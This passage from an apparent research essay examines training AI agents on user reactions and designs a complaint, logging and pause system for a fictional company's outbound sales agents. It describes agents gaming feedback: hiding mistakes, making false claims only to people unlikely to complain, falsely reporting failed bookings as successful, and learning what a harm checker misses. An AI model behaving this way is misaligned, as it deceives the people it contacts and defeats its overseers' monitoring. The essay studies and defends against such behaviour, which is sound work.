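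Other teams are building agents that keep learning while people use them. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a second model judges whether each user reply is a good sign, a bad sign or neither, and extracts a hint if the reply contains a correction. The agent adapted to simulated users' preferences in about ten sessions. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) describes an agent that learns from the day's interactions while its user is away, and tests it on one simulated user over four days. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) deals with agents that get one try at each task and one piece of feedback, because users then move on. The pressure to avoid bad reactions would continue after such agents are released.

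The argument for training on reactions seems strongest when the person reacting can check the result, as when users can see whether an answer follows the requested format or programmers can see whether code runs. It is weakest when they can't, as with the failed booking, because their reaction then depends on what the agent tells them. All of this evidence comes from real or simulated users of a chatbot or agent. None of these studies trained an agent on the reactions of strangers it had contacted, who usually know less about what the agent did and have less reason to explain what was wrong.

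### Training on some signals and holding back others

A developer can train on some reactions and use others only as a check. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta uses reward models, which are trained on people's judgements, to estimate whether a new version of its chatbot is better than the last. Versions that did well with the public usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on conversations from the public but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. In a live test of that version, the number of people using the chatbot stayed almost the same, but they used it 2.9% less.

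The disagreement between the two scores was a warning that the chatbot had overfitted to one of them. Nie and colleagues now treat such a gap, or a win rate above 65%, as a red flag. They also used predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose replies for the chatbot's training examples, not as a direct training target.

Version 12 scored 70.7% even though Meta kept the conversations it used for testing separate from those it used for training. So holding back some people's reactions for testing isn't enough if testing and training use the same kind of signal. An operator who trains on complaints from 90% of an agent's contacts and checks complaints from the other 10% would probably see complaints fall in both groups, because an agent that hides its mistakes would hide them from both.

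Holding back a different kind of reaction as a check helps only if that reaction would fail for different reasons. Section 5 suggested acting on spam reports and only monitoring blocks, but if quiet shopkeepers also rarely block senders, both numbers will fall when the sales agent switches to contacting those shopkeepers. A survey of random contacts would still reveal the harms that people had noticed, and someone could check a sample of the messages for harms they had missed.

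A signal held back from training loses its independence gradually. If an operator retrains the agent every time the survey results are bad and keeps only the changes that improve them, the survey has become part of the training.

### Penalising only confirmed harm

An operator could have someone check complaints against the agent's logs and penalise the agent only for those that turn out to be justified. The agent would then receive no penalty when a person complains about an honest refusal or about learning that they are talking to an AI. This would reduce the pressure to hide bad news.

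Confirming every complaint would not stop the agent from choosing quiet people. The table at the start of this section contains no false alarms, so all five scores would stay the same. The operator could instead give more weight to complaints from people who rarely make them. If a complaint from a quiet shopkeeper counted ten times as much, the agent would lose an average of 0.5 points for harming someone in either group, more than the 0.2 it gains. But the operator would have to know how often each group complains, and the weights would become wrong if the agent learned to make its false claims harder to notice.

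Checking a random sample for harm avoids part of this problem. Suppose the operator checks 5% of all contacts, whether or not they complained, and finds every harm among them. With a penalty of five points per confirmed harm, the agent loses an average of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 points per harm, and emailing people who are unlikely to complain no longer helps it. If the checker misses a quarter of the harms, the average loss falls to about 0.19 points, and false claims again earn the agent more points than they lose.

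An agent under this kind of penalty has a reason to learn what the checker misses. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove conversations it judged harmful from the good examples used in training. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, which the checker was worse at recognising. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't solve the problem either. Even when they made up 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot still gave harmful encouragement, although it did better on the standard tests.

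### Small and large penalties

A small penalty gives the agent less reason to cheat, but also less reason to behave better. If each complaint takes one point off the sales agent's score instead of five, halving its false claims lowers the score from 289 to 274.5, while emailing only quiet shopkeepers still raises it to 298. An improvement that reduces sales raises the score only if the penalty is large enough, whereas a trick that doesn't reduce sales raises it under any penalty above zero.

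Meta's experiment with hearts supports the same conclusion. Compared with the version that used a weight of 0.3, the 0.1 version had about a third of the increase in hearts, a quarter of the loss in helpfulness, and about three fifths of the increase in goodbyes. These proportions are approximate because the estimated gain in hearts has a 95% range from under 1% to nearly 19%. The smaller weight limited the damage but made the side effect harder to see, and Han and colleagues saw no obvious cheating when they read the 0.1 version's replies.

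A large penalty can deter harm even to people who rarely complain. For the sales agent, it would have to exceed 0.2 / 0.01 = 20 points per complaint. But a penalty that large also makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose the agent makes no false claims, sells to 260 shopkeepers and still draws five complaints from people it hasn't harmed. At 50 points per complaint, it loses 250 of its 260 points, so it has almost no reason to email anyone. Composer showed a milder form of this behavior when it avoided penalties by making fewer edits.

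### Choosing between versions

An operator who never trains on complaints may still compare several versions of an agent and keep the one that draws the fewest. This is also optimisation, but slower. Choosing one of eight versions uses at most three bits of information, equivalent to three yes-or-no answers, whereas Composer's training uses billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from user interactions in each cycle. A few rounds of selection therefore give an agent much less chance to develop an elaborate trick, but a single round can be enough to select a version that already has one.

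OpenAI selected HH in this way after training had already pushed the model towards what users liked. Commercial goals can keep pushing models in that direction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

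Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, which the company had not trained to earn hearts, the predictions closely tracked the hearts users actually gave (a correlation of 0.95). This supports using the predictions to screen such models, but doesn't show that they would remain as accurate after many rounds of choosing the highest-scoring version.

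How the operator selects matters as much as how often. Suppose an operator has ten versions of the sales agent:

| Versions | Behaviour | Complaint rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Honest, with a few false alarms | 0.06% |
| 3 | Makes crude false claims | 0.3% |
| 2 | Makes false claims only to quiet people | 0.02% |

If the operator rejects every version with a complaint rate above 0.1% and picks one of the remaining seven at random, the chance of getting an honest agent rises from 50% to 71%. If it instead picks the version with the lowest rate, it always gets a dishonest one. Setting a complaint limit is therefore safer than choosing the version with the fewest complaints. The operator can then compare the versions that pass by surveying a random sample of the people each one contacted.

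## How would an operator build a working complaint system for an agent?

Suppose a company called Tillwright sells card terminals. It runs 20 agents that share one set of instructions. Each working day they email 4,000 shopkeepers and phone another 1,000, none of whom asked to hear from Tillwright. The company wants to know quickly when an agent harms someone, and to be able to stop it. This example is invented, but most parts of the system below have been used for years in email, telephone marketing and internet research.

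The system depends on a gateway, a piece of software that sits between the agents and everyone else. The agents write the emails and hold the conversations, but only the gateway has the passwords for the email accounts and phone lines. This lets it enforce the rules below even when an agent doesn't follow its instructions.

### Saying who is getting in touch

Every email and call begins with a notice that it comes from an AI agent working for Tillwright, and includes a phone number that a person answers.

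In a 2021 privacy study that skipped this step, researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities sent automated emails asking websites how they handled requests under European and Californian privacy law. MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that the emails requested an answer within 45 days and mentioned neither Princeton nor a research project. Some recipients feared an investigation or a lawsuit.

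Princeton University explains on the study's website that software chose the addresses and gave each one a confidence rating. It sent a request describing the study to addresses with a fairly high rating, and messages imitating enquiries from ordinary users to those with a very high rating. As a result, the people most likely to be responsible for privacy law at a website received the disguised messages.

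The blog post *"Questions About GDPR Data Access Process" Spam from Virginia* (2021) reported the emails as spam on 21 April, but the team kept sending them until 15 December, nearly eight months later. The researchers may never have seen the post. Recipients could reply to the emails, but the invented senders hid that a university was responsible, so an annoyed recipient had no reason to complain to Princeton. Princeton's ethics board had reviewed the methods and decided that the study was not human subjects research, so advance review had not prevented the problem either.

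ZMap, a tool released in 2013, can probe almost every address on the internet. The research team that built it gave its scanning machines names that identified them as research scanners, and each machine hosted a web page that explained the scans and how to opt out. In about a year and 200 scans, 145 recipients of the probes wrote to the team. Most either warned that its machines might be infected or politely asked to be excluded. Fifteen were hostile, and in two cases someone attacked the network of the team's university in return.

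Most of these messages came to the published addresses, but some went to the university's help desk, its chief security officer or a departmental administrator. Tillwright's receptionists and sales staff therefore need to know where to forward a complaint. Most people never look at the logs that record scans, so the low total doesn't show that few people minded them.

In *Ten Years of ZMap*, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024) advise researchers to start small and check how a scan will look to the people who receive it. For example, some harmless connections show up in a website's logs as failed login attempts. Tillwright could show each new script to ten shopkeepers before using it. The Princeton team might well have learned from a similar test with ten website owners that a stranger who cites a law and sets a deadline sounds like a lawyer.

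### A reference code and two buttons

The gateway puts a random reference code, such as K7QM-2XRD, in every email. It stores the code with the recipient, the time, the agent, the version of the instructions and the matching place in the log. Eight characters drawn from 32 letters and digits give about 1.1 trillion possible codes. Tillwright makes 1.3 million contacts a year, so someone who makes up a code has about one chance in 850,000 of matching a real one. Few people will write down a code during a phone call, so the gateway looks up calls by phone number and time.

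Chan and colleagues propose that agents in general carry an identifier on their messages, purchases and requests to websites. The identifier would link to an "agent card", which could list the system the agent runs on, the tools it can use and the people responsible for it. A regulator who received reports of a scam could match the identifier to the card and ask the operator to investigate the agent or shut it down. Chan and colleagues warn that a more detailed card is also more intrusive, because information about an agent can reveal a lot about its user.

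Every Tillwright email has two buttons. "Stop contacting me" takes one click and doesn't require a reason. "Report a problem" opens a short form with questions about what happened, what harm it did and whether anyone is still at risk. Because the buttons are separate, Tillwright doesn't have to guess, as senders to Gmail users do, which complaints are really requests to unsubscribe. The form accepts reports without a code, because the owner of a rival business won't have one.

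On a call, the person can object in any words, press a key or ask for a human. US rules require something similar for marketing calls that use an artificial voice to reach homes or mobiles. The company must offer a spoken or keypress opt-out within two seconds of identifying the caller. When someone uses it, the company must add their number to its do-not-call list and end the call. These calls generally require prior consent, which strangers haven't given, so in the US Tillwright's agents can cold-call little besides business landlines.

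### One list for every agent

When someone asks Tillwright to stop, the gateway adds them to a suppression list that covers all 20 agents and both email and phone. The gateway checks the list just before each contact. If it checked only when an agent planned its day, a person who objected at ten in the morning could still get a call at noon.

US law sets these minimum standards:

| | Commercial email | Marketing calls and texts to homes and mobiles |
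|---|---|---|
| Deadline for acting on a request to stop | 10 business days | A reasonable time, and at most 10 business days |
| How people can ask | By replying or visiting a single web page, for at least 30 days after the email | By any reasonable method |
| How long the request lasts | Until the person agrees to hear from the company again | Five years for a do-not-call request |

The email rules also cover messages to businesses, so they protect shopkeepers. The gateway can act on a request within seconds, so Tillwright has no good reason to use the ten days.

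The ZMap team had to decide how much one request should cover. It excluded 3,753,899 internet addresses at the request of 91 organisations and individuals. Two requests from internet providers accounted for about half of those addresses, many of which presumably belonged to customers who had not asked to be excluded.

Durumeric and colleagues found they had to verify that exclusion requests were genuine, and Microsoft, which also scans the internet, asks for details that help it confirm who owns an address. Tillwright should check a request that covers all 40 branches of a chain, but not one from a single shopkeeper. Tillwright would lose at most one sale from a false request for one shop, but asking for proof would discourage many people with genuine requests.

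The ZMap team now lets exclusions expire after one to two years, because internet addresses change hands, and reports that the vast majority of people don't ask to be excluded again. Some may no longer own the address, and others may not have noticed that the scans resumed. Phone numbers change hands too, but the five-year rule prevents Tillwright from copying this policy for calls to homes and mobiles. Tillwright has little reason to let email requests expire.

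A stop-contact list that several companies share would help people who hear from agents on different platforms, like the software founder in Section 2. Durumeric and colleagues doubt that institutions should share their exclusion lists, partly because the lists go out of date. US law also bars a company from selling or passing on the email address of someone who has opted out, except to a firm it has hired to help it obey the law. The list would also be valuable to spammers, because it consists of addresses that real people read.

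Scrambling the phone numbers on a do-not-contact list with a hash, a one-way function, gives them little protection. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a computer that tries a billion a second can hash them all in ten seconds. It would be safer to have a central service that tells a company whether it may contact a particular person and limits how many people the company can ask about. The US already has a national do-not-call registry, which most telemarketers must check at least every 31 days, but it covers personal numbers, not business ones.

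### Counting what each person receives

The gateway counts contacts per recipient across all the agents and refuses a second contact within a month unless the person has replied. Without this rule, some shopkeepers would hear from Tillwright repeatedly by chance. If the agents chose at random from a directory of 200,000 shops and made 100,000 contacts in a month, about 2,900 shops would get three or more.

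The limit hardly affects Tillwright, since an agent that can't contact one shop can choose another. The gateway has to reserve a shop before an agent contacts it. Otherwise two agents could check the count at the same moment, both find it is zero, and both contact the shop.

### From a report to its cause

When a report arrives, the reference code takes staff straight to the log of that contact. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping three kinds of information for investigators: logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used. They sort the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The lie about the rival's card terminal could come from any of these:

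| Type of cause | How it could produce the lie | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The instructions tell agents to stress rivals' security problems | New instructions |
| Contextual factor | The agent read a false claim on a website | A restricted list of sources |
| Cognitive error | The agent confused the terminal with another model that did fail a test | A check of every factual claim against its source |

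Staff with only the complaint could not tell these apart. Even a log may not be enough if it leaves out what the agent read. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, points out that agents combine tools and data as they work, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Tillwright therefore has to save the web pages an agent used as well as their addresses.

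Tillwright also has to keep its logs long enough for complaints to arrive. Chan and colleagues mention a Google service that kept logs for only 72 hours to protect its customers' privacy. If complaints arrive a week after the contact on average, with the spread of delays assumed in Section 6, Tillwright would still have the log for only 35% of complaints with 72-hour retention. If the average delay is a month, keeping logs for 90 days covers 95%.

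Suppose Tillwright gets 25 requests to stop and five reports a day. Trained staff read all five reports and a random ten of the requests, together with their logs. They include requests because someone the agent misled may just click "Stop contacting me". At ten minutes each, this takes two and a half hours a day. Two people independently judge a tenth of the cases. If they often disagree about which ones involve harm, Tillwright can't trust its count of confirmed harms much. Requests and reports leave out everyone who did nothing, so the company also needs the random surveys from Section 6.

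*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a broader system in which both agents and people would file incident reports, with filters to stop worthless reports from swamping useful ones. A shopkeeper's own AI assistant might then report a Tillwright agent for making a false claim. This could reveal harms that the shopkeeper hasn't noticed, but it would also make it much easier to flood the system with reports.

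### When to pause, slow down or carry on

| What Tillwright receives | What it does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A request to stop | Ends sales contact with that person | The person wants no more contact, but may not have been harmed |
| A rise in complaints large enough to set off the alarm in Section 6 | Cuts all the agents to a quarter of their volume and investigates | The cause may be more harm, more publicity or a different audience |
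| One credible report of serious harm | Pauses every agent with the same instructions | Other people have probably suffered the same harm without reporting it |

A report is credible if it describes a specific event and nothing in Tillwright's records contradicts it. Serious harm includes lost money, threats, danger to someone's health and damaging false claims about a person or business. Tillwright also pauses the agents if they contact someone who asked them to stop, because that suggests the suppression list has failed for everyone on it.

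Dai and colleagues would act on patterns across many reports, because one person's bad experience doesn't necessarily mean the whole system has a problem. That makes sense for ordinary complaints, but when the harm is serious, waiting for a pattern means letting many more people suffer it. If only 5% of harmed people report, one genuine report means the agent has already harmed about 20 people on average.

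A staff member decides whether a report is credible, which takes minutes because they don't yet have to establish that it is true. If nobody opens a report of serious harm within half an hour, the gateway automatically pauses the agents, provided the report has a valid reference code. Without this requirement, a competitor could trigger the pause by sending false reports at night. A bystander has no code, so their report has to wait until someone reads it.

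Slowing the agents gives staff time to read the logs and survey recipients, and gives late complaints time to arrive. It doesn't by itself reduce the harm the agents do before the numbers become clear. In Section 6, detecting a doubling of harm from complaints alone took about 36,500 contacts. Tillwright's agents make that many in about seven working days at full volume and 29 at quarter volume, and they harm the same number of people either way.

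### What a needless pause costs

A pause is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the profit it loses:

p × h × L > c

Here p is the chance that the report is right, h is the number of people the agents harm per hour if so, L is the average loss per person, and c is the profit lost per hour of pause. Suppose the report says an agent lied about a rival's terminal. The agents contact 500 shopkeepers an hour, and the lie leads 2% of them to spend $150 on a terminal they don't need. Then h × L is 10 × $150 = $1,500 an hour. If a pause costs $200 an hour, Tillwright should pause whenever the report has more than a 13% chance of being right.

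Checking the report properly takes four hours:

| | The report is right | The report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agents | $800 in lost profit | $800 in lost profit |
| Carry on | $6,000 in losses to shopkeepers | No cost |

If only one such report in ten is right, carrying on costs $600 on average. Pausing would cost more than that if Tillwright lost all the delayed sales, but it can send most of the emails the next day. If it recovers 80% of those sales, the pause costs $160 and is worthwhile for any report with at least a 3% chance of being right. The calculation leaves out the rival's lost orders, which are another reason to pause.

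Tillwright loses money when it pauses its agents, while the harm from letting them continue falls on the shopkeepers. A company that considered only its own profit would therefore set L to zero and never pause. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales has to decide in advance how much weight Tillwright will give other people's losses.

Pausing some agents can itself cause harm. Customers who rely on an agent for fraud alerts would be worse off if the alerts stopped, so the operator needs a simpler replacement, such as a fixed text message.

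The operator also needs a reliable way to stop the agents. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, but none for four agents that can act autonomously. On some business platforms, a company can't stop one agent without stopping all of them. Chan and colleagues add that an agent may have created other agents, which also have to be stopped. Tillwright can avoid these problems by having the gateway block everything that any agent tries to send.

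### Telling the people affected

If staff confirm the harm, Tillwright keeps the agents paused until it has fixed the cause, and it writes to everyone who received the false claim. The Princeton team did this on a large scale. It first consulted people who run email systems, since another mass email could have made matters worse. In one follow-up message, dated 28 December and signed Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation (2021), the team named the domain that had sent the earlier email and the website it had asked about, told the recipient to disregard that email, and apologised.

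The correction came 13 days after the team stopped sending. It would have been little help to anyone who had already paid a lawyer for advice. Tillwright can be faster, because the gateway already records who received which claim. Tillwright should also write to the rival, who had no other way of finding out.

### Who sees a complaint

Chan and colleagues distinguish between totals, records with names removed and records that identify people, and argue that everyone should get the least detail that their task requires. At Tillwright, that could work as follows:

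| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The agents | That they can't contact a person, but not why |
| Sales managers | Totals for each version of the instructions |
| Engineers | Reports and logs without names or contact details |
| Complaint staff | Full records of the cases they handle |
| Regulators | Full records, when they show a need for them |

Removing a name doesn't always hide who complained. A report from "a florist" in a village with one florist identifies its author, so staff also have to remove other identifying details before passing the report on.

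The agents don't see complaints, which protects people from the kind of attack Scott Shambaugh suffered. An agent might still work out from the gateway's refusals who had complained, so the gateway gives the same answer whether a person has objected, has already heard from Tillwright that month or is on the list for some other reason. It also holds back any public post that names someone Tillwright has contacted until a human reviewer approves it. For the reasons in Section 9, reports also stay out of the agents' training data.

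People can retaliate too. A salesperson who has lost a commission may want to phone the shopkeeper and argue. Only complaint staff should therefore be able to contact a complainant, and only to ask about the report or explain its outcome.

The Princeton team deleted all responses to its study on 31 December 2021, after many people urged it to. Tillwright can't delete everything, because it needs a person's address to avoid contacting them again. It can keep the address and the date of the request, and delete the description of what happened once the case is closed and nobody can still bring a legal claim over it.

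### Complaining to someone else

Some people will not trust Tillwright to judge its own agents. Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a national market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The Act's timetable set this right to begin on 2 August 2026. The rival's owner can use this right without ever having dealt with Tillwright.

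Article 85 requires the authority to take complaints into account in its supervision, but it doesn't guarantee the complainant a remedy. The complaint also has to concern a breach of the Act. A complaint that an agent hid that it was an AI could qualify, but the lie about the card terminal would normally fall under advertising or competition law. Article 85 also doesn't require companies to run their own complaint systems.

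In Dai and colleagues' proposal for aggregated individual reporting, affected people report their experiences with a particular system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. The administrator can be the company that runs the system, an organisation that uses it, or an independent body such as a charity or regulator. Tillwright collects the complaints about its own agent, so it has a financial interest in a low count. It could reduce this conflict by automatically sending a copy of each report, with the complainant's permission, to a shopkeepers' association.

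### What has been tried on AI agents

| Part of the system | Use with AI agents so far |
|---|---|
| Saying that the sender is an AI and naming the operator | AI Village's emails did both |
| A technical identifier | ChatGPT Agent signs its requests to websites; wider schemes are proposals |
| One opt-out for all of a platform's agents | iLands added one in September 2026 |
| A limit on contacts per recipient | iLands was considering one |
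| A stop-contact list shared between companies | A proposal for agents; the US has a registry for telemarketing |
| Linking a complaint to a log | Researchers have tested a method, described in Section 1 |
| Standard records of incidents | A proposal by Ezell and colleagues |
| Pausing an agent after one serious report | A proposal, borrowed from the way banks freeze suspicious payments |
| Aggregated individual reporting | Researchers have studied it with an AI tool that writes medical notes |

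Dai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that, as far as they knew, no public system that aggregates individual reports about AI was in mainstream use. The tool for medical notes is a limited precedent, because the people who report on it are health workers who use it and can see its mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* finds no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents.

The latest AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, describes 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. None of its 45 categories of information covers whether an outsider can complain about an agent. The closest covers bug bounties and vulnerability reports. The Index also finds that business platforms generally leave it to their customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

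Even researchers had trouble getting answers from companies. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* explains that the team gave companies four weeks to correct its draft entries. Only 23% responded, and the team received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. The four weeks included Christmas, and a request from researchers isn't a complaint, so these figures only hint at how a member of the public would fare.

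Tillwright can test its complaint system before anyone needs it. Each month it could ask 20 people outside the company to each submit a test complaint, some through the form and others by replying to an email, telling the agent on the phone or writing to the head office. If only 17 reach the complaint staff, about 15% of real complaints may be going missing too, and Tillwright can trace the three lost tests to look for the fault.
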